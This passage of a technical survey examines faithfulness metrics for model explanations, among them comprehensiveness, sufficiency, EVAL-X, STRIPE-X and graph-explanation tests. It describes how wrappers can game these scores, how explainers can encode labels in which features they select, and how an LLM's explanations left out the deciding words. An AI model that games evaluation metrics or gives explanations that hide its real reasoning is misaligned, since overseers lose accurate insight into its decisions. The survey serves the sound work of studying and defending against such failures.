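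Zhou and Shah found the searched highlights mostly free of the flaws they had expected. The searched rankings did best on a related metric, the share of words that must be removed before the model changes its decision, with 25.2% compared with 28.1% for LIME. If the search had exploited quirks in the model's response to particular fragments, small changes to the ranking should have ruined the scores. The scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but they stayed the highest on comprehensiveness and sufficiency even after many words had swapped places. Zhou and Shah also randomised the labels and added a telltale sentence to the reviews with one of the two labels, so that a model could succeed only by using that sentence. The search found 92% of the telltale words, and LIME found 84%.

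They conclude that searched highlights are a strong baseline and that new methods should show how they are better. This is reasonable if the model behaves sensibly on fragments. They also argue that the metrics have a loophole because the explanation method has access to everything the evaluator knows, whereas in an ordinary accuracy test the evaluator holds back the correct labels. But a search is only harmful if the best-scoring explanation is bad. A forecaster who somehow knew tomorrow's weather would get the best possible Brier score by reporting it truthfully. Likewise, an explanation method that can compute a good faithfulness metric in advance should produce faithful explanations, so we should examine the explanations that the search finds.

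### Preferring real highlights to random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured each metric's diagnosticity, which they define as the probability that the metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, they paired the output of a real method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, with random numbers, and assumed that the real method was very likely to be more faithful. They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset.

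Comprehensiveness gave the real explanation the better score in 76.7% of pairs for BERT, a widely used language model, and in 75.5% for a simpler neural network. Sufficiency did so in 73.6% and 75.1%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%. These two metrics had the best averages of the six in the study, and Chan and colleagues recommend both.

The result is useful for comparing honest methods on an unaltered model, but it is not evidence that the scores resist optimisation. If someone changed comprehensiveness so that highlighting only the first full stop always earned a perfect score, anyone could get the top score that way. Diagnosticity would barely change, because it is an average over typical explanations, and real methods and random numbers would hardly ever produce that highlight.

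The wrapper reverses some of the preferences that Chan and colleagues tested for. After wrapping, random highlights score higher than integrated gradients on Movies (0.77 against 0.74) and higher than attention on BoolQ (0.77 against 0.75). The random rows for the two datasets are identical, so one may be wrong, but random highlights outscore a real method whichever row is correct.

### Repairs for unfamiliar inputs

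Even without a wrapper, deleting or masking words creates out-of-distribution inputs, and a model's behaviour on them can be arbitrary. Hase and colleagues imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a highlight, an evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, which the model never saw in training. The model's output for that token depends largely on its random initialization and the developer's settings. Because every comprehensiveness score for the model subtracts that output, two developers could train on identical data and get different scores for the same highlight.

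Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a masked copy of each training text, which keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but in some tests it raises accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points. It also makes high scores harder to get. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness that random search could find fell from 55.8 points out of 100 to 31.6. They explain that words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

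They admit that random starting numbers may still have some influence. The remedy also requires control over training, which outsiders rarely have. And it would probably not stop a wrapper, because masked text is as easy to recognise as before. A developer could train a model on masked text, as recommended, and wrap it afterwards. (ROAR, an earlier repair, retrains a model after removing the highlighted parts, so it no longer tests the original model.)

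Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. They then remove a random share of the highlight rather than all of it, and never more of the input than the copy lost during fine-tuning. To check the metric, they added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so that they knew the correct ranking. In one image test, the ordinary removal score tended to rank noisier explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.81 with the noise ranking (−1 would have been perfect). F-Fidelity's correlation was −0.60 in that test and −1.00 in the three other main image tests.

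On text, the ordinary scores already ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler metrics for models that handle missing words well. This is compatible with the wrapper result, because language models may respond sensibly to missing words until a wrapper replaces that response. The F-Fidelity test used only ordinary explanations with noise added, so it has the same gap as diagnosticity. The F-Fidelity score also describes the fine-tuned copy, which may not behave exactly like the model in use.

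A more recent repair leaves the model unchanged. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image. They fit a linear correction to the model's outputs so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on complete inputs as closely as possible. The correction needs only the model's raw output scores, and in their medical tests it often matched or outperformed retraining.

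Sridhar and colleagues report better sufficiency scores for LIME and SHAP on the brain scans as evidence that the correction improves explanations. But sufficiency scores improve when a model keeps its original answer on a masked input, which is what they fitted the correction to do. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the correction itself, with no change in how well LIME or SHAP picks out the important regions.

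### What the scores elicit

Even if models behaved better on masked text, the scores would still ignore the size of the attribution values. Suppose one attribution gives "great" 0.5 and "like" 0.1, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.01, and both give every other word zero. The order is the same, so the evaluator removes the same words and both attributions get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If removing "great" lowers the model's confidence by 0.2, both values for "great" are wrong, but neither attribution gets a lower score. Comprehensiveness rewards a large drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency rewards a small drop when only those words are kept, but neither score compares a predicted change with the actual one.

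In the previous section's terms, comprehensiveness with a fixed number of words elicits the set of words whose removal lowers the model's confidence the most. Sufficiency elicits the set that best preserves the confidence by itself. Both are real properties of the model, and highlights that maximise comprehensiveness are truthful if the reader takes them to mean exactly "removing these words lowers the confidence the most". However, most readers want to know more, such as how much the confidence falls, or what would happen if the author had chosen different words.

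Zhou and Shah trained models on texts in which small word choices, such as "a" versus "the", revealed the label. Deleting "the" does not turn it into "a", so deletion does not test how the model would treat a text with the other label. The highlights found by search included only 54% to 60% of the deciding words, while SHAP's included 62% to 65% despite scoring much lower on the metric.

The correspondence metrics of Shanklin and colleagues, such as infidelity, compare a prediction with the outcome. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also requires this comparison, which comprehensiveness and sufficiency lack. It defines an attribution as faithful if the attribution predicts the effects of specified changes within a set tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second condition, like the repairs, deals with unfamiliar text.

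For example, suppose the highlights in the film review had to come with a forecast that removing them lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.4. This forecast has a squared error of zero for the original model. The wrapped model returns 0 instead, so the error is 0.16. The wrapper would make the score worse unless the explanation included what the wrapper does to incomplete texts. A developer could still have the wrapper return 0.5 for every incomplete text and forecast 0.5 each time. Those forecasts would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing from them about how the model treats real reviews.

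## Explanations that reveal the label by which features they pick

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a hypothetical method that explains each diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia or the common cold by selecting one fact about the patient. If all the symptoms and lab results make pneumonia likely, it selects the patient's height, and otherwise it selects their hair colour. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is selected.

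Explanation methods can learn on their own to reveal the label by which features they select. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained the L2X method to explain handwritten digit classification by selecting a single pixel in each image. A second network, given only that pixel, identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. Puli and colleagues note that the pixel was a black background pixel, so the network must have relied on its location.

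Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give wrong results because models behave strangely on fragments of text. In these examples, as with the punctuation code in the first section, the choice of features can reveal the label by itself.

### What counts as encoding

Puli and colleagues call such explanations encoding and define them precisely. Let *v* be a set of features and *x*ᵥ their values. Let *E*ᵥ equal 1 if the explanation selects exactly the features in *v*, and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, with positive probability, it selects some *v* with values *a* for which

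$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \;\neq\; q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

where *q* is the true distribution of inputs and labels. In other words, the label *y* still depends on the selection for someone who already knows the selected values. A height of 170 cm tells a doctor nothing about pneumonia, but the fact that the explanation selected height makes pneumonia likely.

An explanation is encoding only if the values of the selected features leave some doubt about whether it would select those features, and resolving that doubt changes the probability of the label. An explanation that always selects the same features leaves no doubt, so it is not encoding. An explanation that chooses between features by tossing a coin is not encoding either, because the coin toss has no connection to the label.

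The pneumonia and digit explanations are examples of position-based encoding, where the selected features are irrelevant and only the choice of features matters. In prediction-based encoding, the explanation method predicts the answer from the whole input, then selects the feature that most strongly suggests that answer by itself. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the explanation selects "terrible" rather than "not great" because "terrible" is usually a stronger sign of a bad review, even though here it describes the day.

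In marginal encoding, an explanation leaves out a feature that controls which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A heart scan may be the best guide if a blood test for troponin (a sign of heart injury) is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be better if the test is normal. An explanation that shows only the more useful image reveals the troponin result through its choice of image, but a reader would conclude that troponin played no part. Marginal encoding is probably the hardest type to notice, because everything the explanation shows is relevant.

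### How methods learn to encode

L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train two networks together: a selector that picks features and a predictor that guesses the label from them. Training rewards correct guesses from few features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the best pair under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one feature for any input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in its choice of feature. For example, a 784-pixel image of a digit has more than enough features to encode ten possible labels.

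Marginal encoding can arise in the same way. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on coffee and iced drinks on warmer days, so temperature matters every day. But these methods hide a feature by setting it to zero, and the predictor can learn that a temperature of zero means "warm day". The selector can then hide the temperature on all warm days without losing accuracy. In tests where the controlling feature fell on each side of its threshold half the time, INVASE marked it as important in only about 51% of cases, close to the 50% this trick would produce. Ellinson and colleagues instead replace hidden values with random draws from the feature's usual distribution, so a hidden feature looks like any other. Their method typically found the controlling feature in every case.

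### ROAR, FRESH and EVAL-X

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the features that the explanation did not select. Researchers explain every training and test image and replace the pixels ranked most important with a fixed value. Then they train a new classifier on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with increasing shares of the pixels. A fast fall in accuracy counts as a good result because it suggests that the explanation found the pixels that mattered.

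However, the new classifier can detect where pixels were removed. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) consider the task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a gap on the same side, and the classifier stays accurate by using the gap's position. ROAR then gives the good explanation a bad score. If researchers remove the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts in the explanation's favour, so the same clue can raise the score instead.

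This mask leakage can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using only the positions of the removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Their remedy, ROAD, fills each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to find. The rank correlation between the two removal orders' rankings of eight attribution methods was −0.01 with a fixed filling value and 0.61 with the new filling. Skipping the retraining also barely changed the rankings, and it saves about 99% of the computation.

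FRESH, as Puli and colleagues describe it, also predicts the label from the unselected features, but it deletes the selected ones instead of masking them. Under both metrics, an explanation is perfect if the remaining features are useless for predicting the label. (Training a new classifier on the selected features would not solve the problem, because it could learn the code.)

EVAL-X tests the selected features without letting a classifier learn the code. Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator model on inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. Since the hiding is random, the pattern of hidden features contains no clue to the label. Ideally, the evaluator learns the true probability of the label given any set of features, *q*(*y* | *x*ᵥ). Researchers then show it only the features that the explanation selects, and average the log score of its predictions:

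$$\text{EVAL-X}(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_v)\big], \qquad v = e(x)$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the set of features that the explanation selects for input *x*. When Jethani and colleagues gave the evaluator the single pixels that L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

The label *y* can be either the correct answer in the data or the model's own output, and Puli and colleagues complain that the literature often fails to distinguish the two. An explanation that predicts the correct answers well may describe the model badly, so a test of faithfulness has to use the model's outputs as labels.

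### An example with three features

Puli and colleagues compare the metrics on a problem with three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *c* = 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* = 0, it equals *b* with probability 0.9. So *c* determines which of the other two features is relevant, but does not predict the label by itself.

An explanation that shows *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0 is an example of marginal encoding. A reader who knows only that *a* = 1 should give *y* = 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if *c* = 1) and 0.5 (if *c* = 0). If the reader also knows that the explanation shows *a* rather than *b*, they can infer that *c* = 1 and should raise the probability to 0.9.

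ROAR and FRESH both give this explanation a perfect score. When *c* = 1, the features left over are *b* and *c*, which are useless for predicting the label, and the same goes for *a* and *c* when *c* = 0. EVAL-X separates it from the best explanations:

| Features shown | EVAL-X score | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.325 | No |
| *c* and the relevant one of *a* and *b* | −0.325 | No |
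| Only the relevant one of *a* and *b* | −0.441 | Yes |
| Always *a* | −0.611 | No |
| Always *c* | −0.693 | No |

The evaluator has not learned the code, so it predicts 0.7 when given *a* = 1. The label matches the feature shown 90% of the time, so the expected score is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.441. An evaluator that had learned the code would predict 0.9 and score −0.325, the same as with the whole input. The explanation in the second row scores −0.325 without a code. It also changes with *c*, but it shows the value of *c*, so the reader can see why the other feature is there.

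### Why the best EVAL-X scores rule out encoding

Puli and colleagues say that a metric weakly detects encoding if no explanation with the best possible score encodes. The three-feature example shows that ROAR and FRESH do not weakly detect encoding. EVAL-X does, and the proof relies on the log score being strictly proper.

For each input *x*, the label has the distribution *q*(*y* | *x*), and the evaluator's forecast is *q*(*y* | *x*ᵥ). The expected score falls short of the best possible one by the average KL divergence between the two:

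$$\text{best score} - \text{EVAL-X}(e) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,q(y\mid x_v)\big)\Big]$$

This is zero only if the forecast equals the true distribution for almost every input. Suppose an explanation achieves that, and consider the inputs for which it selects the same features with the same values. The evaluator makes the same forecast for all of them, so their true distributions must be the same. The average of those distributions, *q*(*y* | *x*ᵥ, *E*ᵥ = 1), therefore equals the forecast, *q*(*y* | *x*ᵥ). The two sides of the definition of encoding are then equal, so the explanation does not encode.

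Squared error would also work in this argument, because it too is strictly proper, but accuracy would not. In the three-feature example, the evaluator is 90% accurate with either the encoding explanation or the full input, so accuracy does not separate them. Puli and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations, where several encoding explanations tied for the best score when the evaluator was judged by accuracy or by AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank positive cases above negative ones.

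The proof also assumes that the evaluator has learned the true probabilities. Puli and colleagues construct a case where it has not. The evaluator is wrongly certain that the label is 1 when its only input is one particular noise feature, and that the label is 0 when its only input is another. An explanation that picks between these two features according to the label gets a perfect score.

Another assumption is that the explanation depends only on the input. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines explanations that also depend on the correct label. Methods such as SHAP and LIME explain one class at a time, so researchers can have them explain the correct one. The explanation can then omit whatever counts against that class. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital note says "pt denies chest pain" and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation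 leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

This label leakage can make an explanation score higher than the full input. In the three-feature example, suppose a method that knows the label shows *c* and the relevant feature if that feature matches the label. If it doesn't match, the method shows the other one of *a* and *b* alone if that one matches, and only *c* if neither does. Its EVAL-X score is −0.147, compared with −0.325 for the full input. The 2023 paper found that many of seven common methods also scored higher than the full input on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. Errors in the evaluator could account for part of this, but leakage was probably the main cause, because methods that never see the label cannot beat the full input on average in theory, and in the experiments they did so only slightly. Explaining the predicted class instead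 of the correct one removes the advantage on average, although a single explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

Even when all the assumptions hold, showing the whole input always gets the best score. EVAL-X therefore needs a length limit, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, but a limit can make the best score unreachable. If an explanation in the three-feature example can show only one feature, the highest possible score is −0.441, and the encoding explanation gets it. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid encoding by training its predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one of four patches in an image, its choices matched a marginal encoding on the whole dataset.

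An explanation can also get the best EVAL-X score without encoding and still be wrong about what would change the model's output, because EVAL-X measures only how well the selected features predict that output. Suppose the lending model's application form records debt in both dollars and euros, but the model uses only the dollar figure. An explanation that selects the euro figure instead gets the same score, since both figures predict the output equally well, even though changing the euro figure would not affect the decision.

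### Ranking imperfect explanations

A metric strongly detects encoding if it scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. EVAL-X does not, because it scores the table's encoding explanation higher than "always *a*" and "always *c*".

Strong detection and order-sensitivity both concern how to rank reports that fall short of the best, but they can conflict. For each of the eight inputs in the three-feature example, one value of the label has a true probability of 0.9. The encoding explanation leads the evaluator to forecast 0.7 for that value, and "always *c*" leads it to forecast 0.5. An order-sensitive score must not rank 0.5 above 0.7, because 0.7 lies between 0.5 and the truth, but strong detection requires ranking "always *c*" above the encoding explanation. So replacing the log score with another strictly proper score would not help, and a strong detector has to use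 something besides the evaluator's forecasts.

Puli and colleagues add a penalty for encoding to EVAL-X and call the result STRIPE-X:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The mutual information *I* measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected values reveal. It is zero on average only if the explanation does not encode. One can estimate it by training another model to predict from the selected values whether the explanation would select those features. The model predicts once with the label and once without. If including the label changes the predictions, the selection and the label are related.

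A non-encoding explanation receives no penalty, and in theory it scores at least as well as a forecast based only on how common each label is. For two equally common labels, that forecast scores −0.69, so a lower STRIPE-X score is a sign of encoding.

They tested this on images with four patches. The patches on the left were red or blue, and those on the right showed cats or dogs. If the colour was blue, the top animal determined the label, and if it was red, the bottom one did. Higher is better for all three metrics:

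| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal (not encoding) | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal (not encoding) | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encodings. This success is partly by design, because Puli and colleagues used a penalty weight α of 20 throughout on the grounds that it gave known encodings lower scores than known non-encoding explanations. The marginal encoding's penalty is about 0.023 before weighting, so the encoding would have stayed above the threshold with any weight below about 12. The evaluator was also far from perfect. The colour and the relevant animal determine the label completely, so the first explanation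 should have scored 0 on EVAL-X.

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations by Llama 3, a language model. They generated 10,000 film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for the words that explained it. In this example, it selected "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it" and "resplendent" when it ended with the reversal. On more than 70% of the data, the explanations showed marginal encoding, because they included the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

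The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The EVAL-X score contributed −0.497, and the rest was the penalty, which was 20 times the estimated mutual information of 0.114. Any weight above about 1.7 would have put the score below the threshold, so the result does not depend on the choice of 20. Puli and colleagues' suggestion that the model disobeyed its instructions is less certain, because the prompt told it to include all the words it had looked at but also to select "as few words as possible".

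Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some penalty weight ranks them correctly, but the weight depends on the pair. In the three-feature example, the encoding explanation's unweighted penalty is 0.102. A weight of 1.7 is enough to rank it below "always *a*", but ranking it below "always *c*" takes a weight of 2.5.

Much larger weights may be necessary when an explanation encodes only rarely. Suppose each case also has a random serial number, and an explanation shows *b* when *c* = 0 and the serial number ends in 00, and *a* otherwise. It shows *b* in one case in 200. The explanation encodes, but its penalty before weighting is only about 0.0004, so a weight of about 190 is necessary to push it below "always *c*". The necessary weight grows without limit as the exceptions become rarer, so no single weight works for every problem. Puli and colleagues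 warn that a large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated penalty.

It is also doubtful that "always *c*" should rank above the explanation with the serial number. The latter is almost identical to "always *a*", which gives the reader true and useful information about the label. "Always *c*" is uninformative about the label, but counts as non-encoding because it never varies. So does an explanation that gives every patient's hair colour, or one that shows nothing. Strong detection requires a metric to rank all of these above an explanation that encodes even slightly. A low STRIPE-X score is therefore a useful warning, but a high rank only means that an explanation is non-encoding, and it may still be uninformative.

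### Encodings with more than one word

Hsia and colleagues found that EVAL-X can fail to detect longer encodings. They took the model's prediction for a film review and picked the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, without using any information about how the model made the prediction. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with 10 and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X detected the single word but not the longer selections.

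Hsia and colleagues' other method searches for words that make the evaluator give the desired answer. Someone with access to the evaluator needs only one suitable word. To test the method without access, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. A single word chosen this way gave the real evaluator an accuracy of 84%. This result depends on using accuracy, since a word that only just changes the predicted label would hardly improve the log score. They report only accuracy and AUROC, so their results do not contradict the proof that the best log scores rule out encoding.

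I would not put the longer selections in the same class as the comma that stands for a label.

The evaluator has no information about how Hsia and colleagues chose the words, so it can reach 92.4% only if the words themselves are good evidence of the sentiment. The selection is one-sided, because a mixed review would yield only its praise or only its complaints, depending on the prediction. The words are still a reasonable explanation of why a review counts as positive, but a much worse explanation of why the model classified it as positive, because any model that made the same predictions would get the same words, even if it did not use any of them.

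## Graph networks that highlight irrelevant nodes

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. Self-explainable graph networks classify graphs in two steps. An extractor reads the whole graph and highlights a subgraph, which serves as the explanation. A classifier then predicts the label from that subgraph alone. The network's prediction for a graph *G* is *f*(*G*) = *g*(*e*(*G*)), where *e* is the extractor and *g* is the classifier.

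*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design can produce explanations completely unrelated to how the network gets its answer, even though the classifier cannot use anything that the explanation leaves out. An earlier paper, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), examined several of these networks and found limitations in both the networks and the metrics used to evaluate them.

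### Green and violet nodes

In their main example, every graph has some red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green node and one violet node. The task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the colours, then highlight the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. The network is always right, but its explanation is a single node that appears in every graph and has no bearing on the answer. This is an encoding explanation, like the background pixel that revealed a digit by its location. The classifier does depend only on the highlighted node, but the explanation leaves out the counting done by the extractor.

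Better training would not necessarily prevent this. Azzolin and colleagues prove that in five published designs, a network with such explanations can reach the lowest possible expected loss. They assume the label is a fixed function of the graph and every graph contains one of these uninformative nodes for each label. They also assume the extractor highlights at least one node and gives "hard" scores, meaning each node is either fully relevant or irrelevant.

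The proof works because the loss is lower for correct predictions and, in most of these designs, for short explanations. In a design called SMGNN, the length penalty is proportional to the share of nodes highlighted. For example, a graph might have 60 blue nodes, 40 red ones, one green and one violet. Highlighting only the violet node incurs 1/102 of the maximum penalty, the smallest penalty for any non-empty explanation. To guarantee a blue majority whatever happens to the rest of the graph, an explanation needs at least 41 blue nodes, which makes the penalty 41 times as large.

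A second version of the theorem replaces the single nodes with small recurring subgraphs, which need not appear in every graph. If these uninformative subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, highlighting them gives a loss no higher than highlighting the true explanation. Both theorems show that networks that highlight irrelevant nodes exist among the good solutions, but not how often training finds them.

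### A benchmark of unfaithful explanations

To test whether faithfulness metrics detect the problem, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained networks to give unfaithful explanations. In outline, they chose irrelevant nodes for each label and rewarded the extractor for highlighting them. They used SMGNN and two other designs: GSAT, which limits how much information the explanation carries, and DIR, which highlights a fixed share of the nodes and is not covered by the theorem.

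Besides the coloured graphs, the experiments used MNISTsp (handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches), MUTAG (molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations) and SST2P (short texts labelled by sentiment, each with one added comma and one added full stop). The planted explanations were, respectively, green and violet nodes, background patches, hydrogen and carbon atoms, and the two added punctuation marks. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with ordinary training. For DIR on MNISTsp, it rose from 42% to 95%, which suggests that a code can make the task easier to learn.

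Most of the metrics change the graph outside the explanation, and they reject an explanation if any of up to 50 altered graphs changes the prediction. Fid+ deletes the explanation itself and rejects it if the prediction stays the same. Every planted explanation is unfaithful, so a perfect metric would reject 100% of them. The ranges cover the three designs:

| Metric | What it changes | Coloured graphs | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
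|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Deletes everything except the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fid+ | Deletes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| RFid− | Deletes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | Swaps the rest of the graph for the rest of another | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | Deletes random nodes and edges outside the explanation | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

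RFid− and Suf could hardly have succeeded on the coloured graphs. RFid− deletes only edges, which does not change the node count. Suf takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, so the majority colour stays the same.

Fid+ fails on MUTAG for another reason. Deleting the highlighted atoms also deletes the code that the classifier uses, so the prediction usually changes and the atoms are scored as important. They were important to the classifier, which is why Azzolin and colleagues consider metrics of this kind unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations.

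Combining Fid− and Fid+ does not solve the problem. If the network in the example receives only the green node, it still predicts no because there are no blue nodes to form a majority. If it receives everything except the green node, the classifier lacks the code and becomes maximally uncertain. The green node therefore passes as both sufficient and necessary.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

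The metric in the last row of the table is Azzolin and colleagues' own. For an explanation *R* of a graph *G*, it is

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\,f(G')\big)$$

where *d* measures the change in the prediction, so lower is better. *G′* can be any graph that contains the whole explanation and is itself part of *G*. There are too many of these to try them all, so the test draws 50 at random. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, does the same for the remaining edges, and reports the largest change it finds.

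The small number of draws probably explains why the test misses about half of the planted explanations on the coloured graphs. In the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, a random draw removes the blue majority 2.8% of the time, so at least one of 50 draws does so about 76% of the time. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, that figure falls to about 0.2%. When Azzolin and colleagues allowed more draws for GSAT on the coloured graphs, the rejection rate rose steadily to about 65%, while the other metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

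A metric could get a high rejection rate by rejecting everything, so as a control, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight all the nodes of the majority colour, or the whole digit and its surroundings. These explanations contain all the information the network needs. The Extension Sufficiency Test rejected 1% of them on the coloured graphs and 1–7% on MNISTsp. Suf rejected 76–93% on the coloured graphs and 35–86% on MNISTsp, which makes its 99% rejection rate on planted explanations much weaker evidence that it can detect bad explanations.

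The test can still reject a faithful explanation because the altered graphs are out-of-distribution inputs. A random half of a molecule's atoms is usually not a molecule, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they think passing a deceptive explanation is worse. The control suggests that such mistakes are uncommon for digits and coloured graphs. It was not run on MUTAG, so it is unclear how many of the rejections on that dataset are due to the unusual inputs.

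EVAL-X, which scores an explanation by how well a separate evaluator can predict the label from it, should in theory also give the green node a low score. The node is in every graph, so if both labels are equally common, the evaluator would give each a probability of one half. Azzolin and colleagues object that training an evaluator on graphs with randomly deleted nodes gives it contradictory signals, since the deletions can change which colour is in the majority. The objection seems too strong, because the evaluator only has to estimate the probability of the original label, but the deletions could make a good evaluator hard to train.

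### Ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs without planting explanations, using settings that favoured short ones. On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted background patches but was still 87% accurate. The Extension Sufficiency Test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On SST2P, DIR often highlighted punctuation and words such as "the". In one run on the coloured graphs, DIR chose the violet node whenever blue was not in the majority, and Fid− accepted all the explanations from that run.

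Some of the unfaithful explanations looked reasonable. In one run, GSAT highlighted a single blue node when blue was in the majority and a single red node otherwise. A reader would probably conclude that the network checked for one node of the right colour, when it was counting them all. The Extension Sufficiency Test rejected 59% of these explanations and Fid− rejected 1%.

Other networks gave much better explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits on MNISTsp, with a rejection rate of 2.4%, and SMGNN highlighted emotional words on SST2P, with a rate of 4.3%. In these small experiments, ordinary training could therefore produce degenerate explanations but did not always do so.

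### The worst case and the average

Most faithfulness metrics average over their comparisons, which can hide a rare but important failure. In the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, the violet node fails on only 2.8% of random draws, so its average score would be about 97%.

Researchers have faced the same choice with feature attributions. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls an explanation stable if adding more features to it never changes the prediction, but says this is hard to enforce in neural networks. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) relaxes the requirement to "soft stability", which measures the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to a given number of features are added. This is a more realistic target for a faithful explanation, but the violet node would also come close to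 meeting it.

Taking the maximum also has a disadvantage, because it cannot distinguish an almost faithful explanation from a code. Suppose an explanation of the same graph highlights 40 of the 60 blue nodes. It fails only if the test keeps all the red nodes and removes all the other blue nodes, which leaves a tie. This is one combination in about 10¹⁸. If the test tried every combination and *d* recorded only whether the label changed, this explanation and the violet node would both get the worst possible score. With 50 random draws, the test would almost certainly pass this explanation and usually reject the violet node. The limited search therefore makes the ranking more sensible, although it also lets some codes pass.

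### A selector that tries to mislead the classifier

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) changes how the network is trained to prevent the selected features from acting as a code for the label. The classifier, Arthur, receives part of an input from either Merlin or Morgana, without knowing which. Merlin picks features that help Arthur find the right label, and Morgana picks features that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur can also answer "don't know".

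They illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur could learn the code. But then Morgana can show the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat. The green and violet nodes would fail in the same way, since Morgana can find both in every graph.

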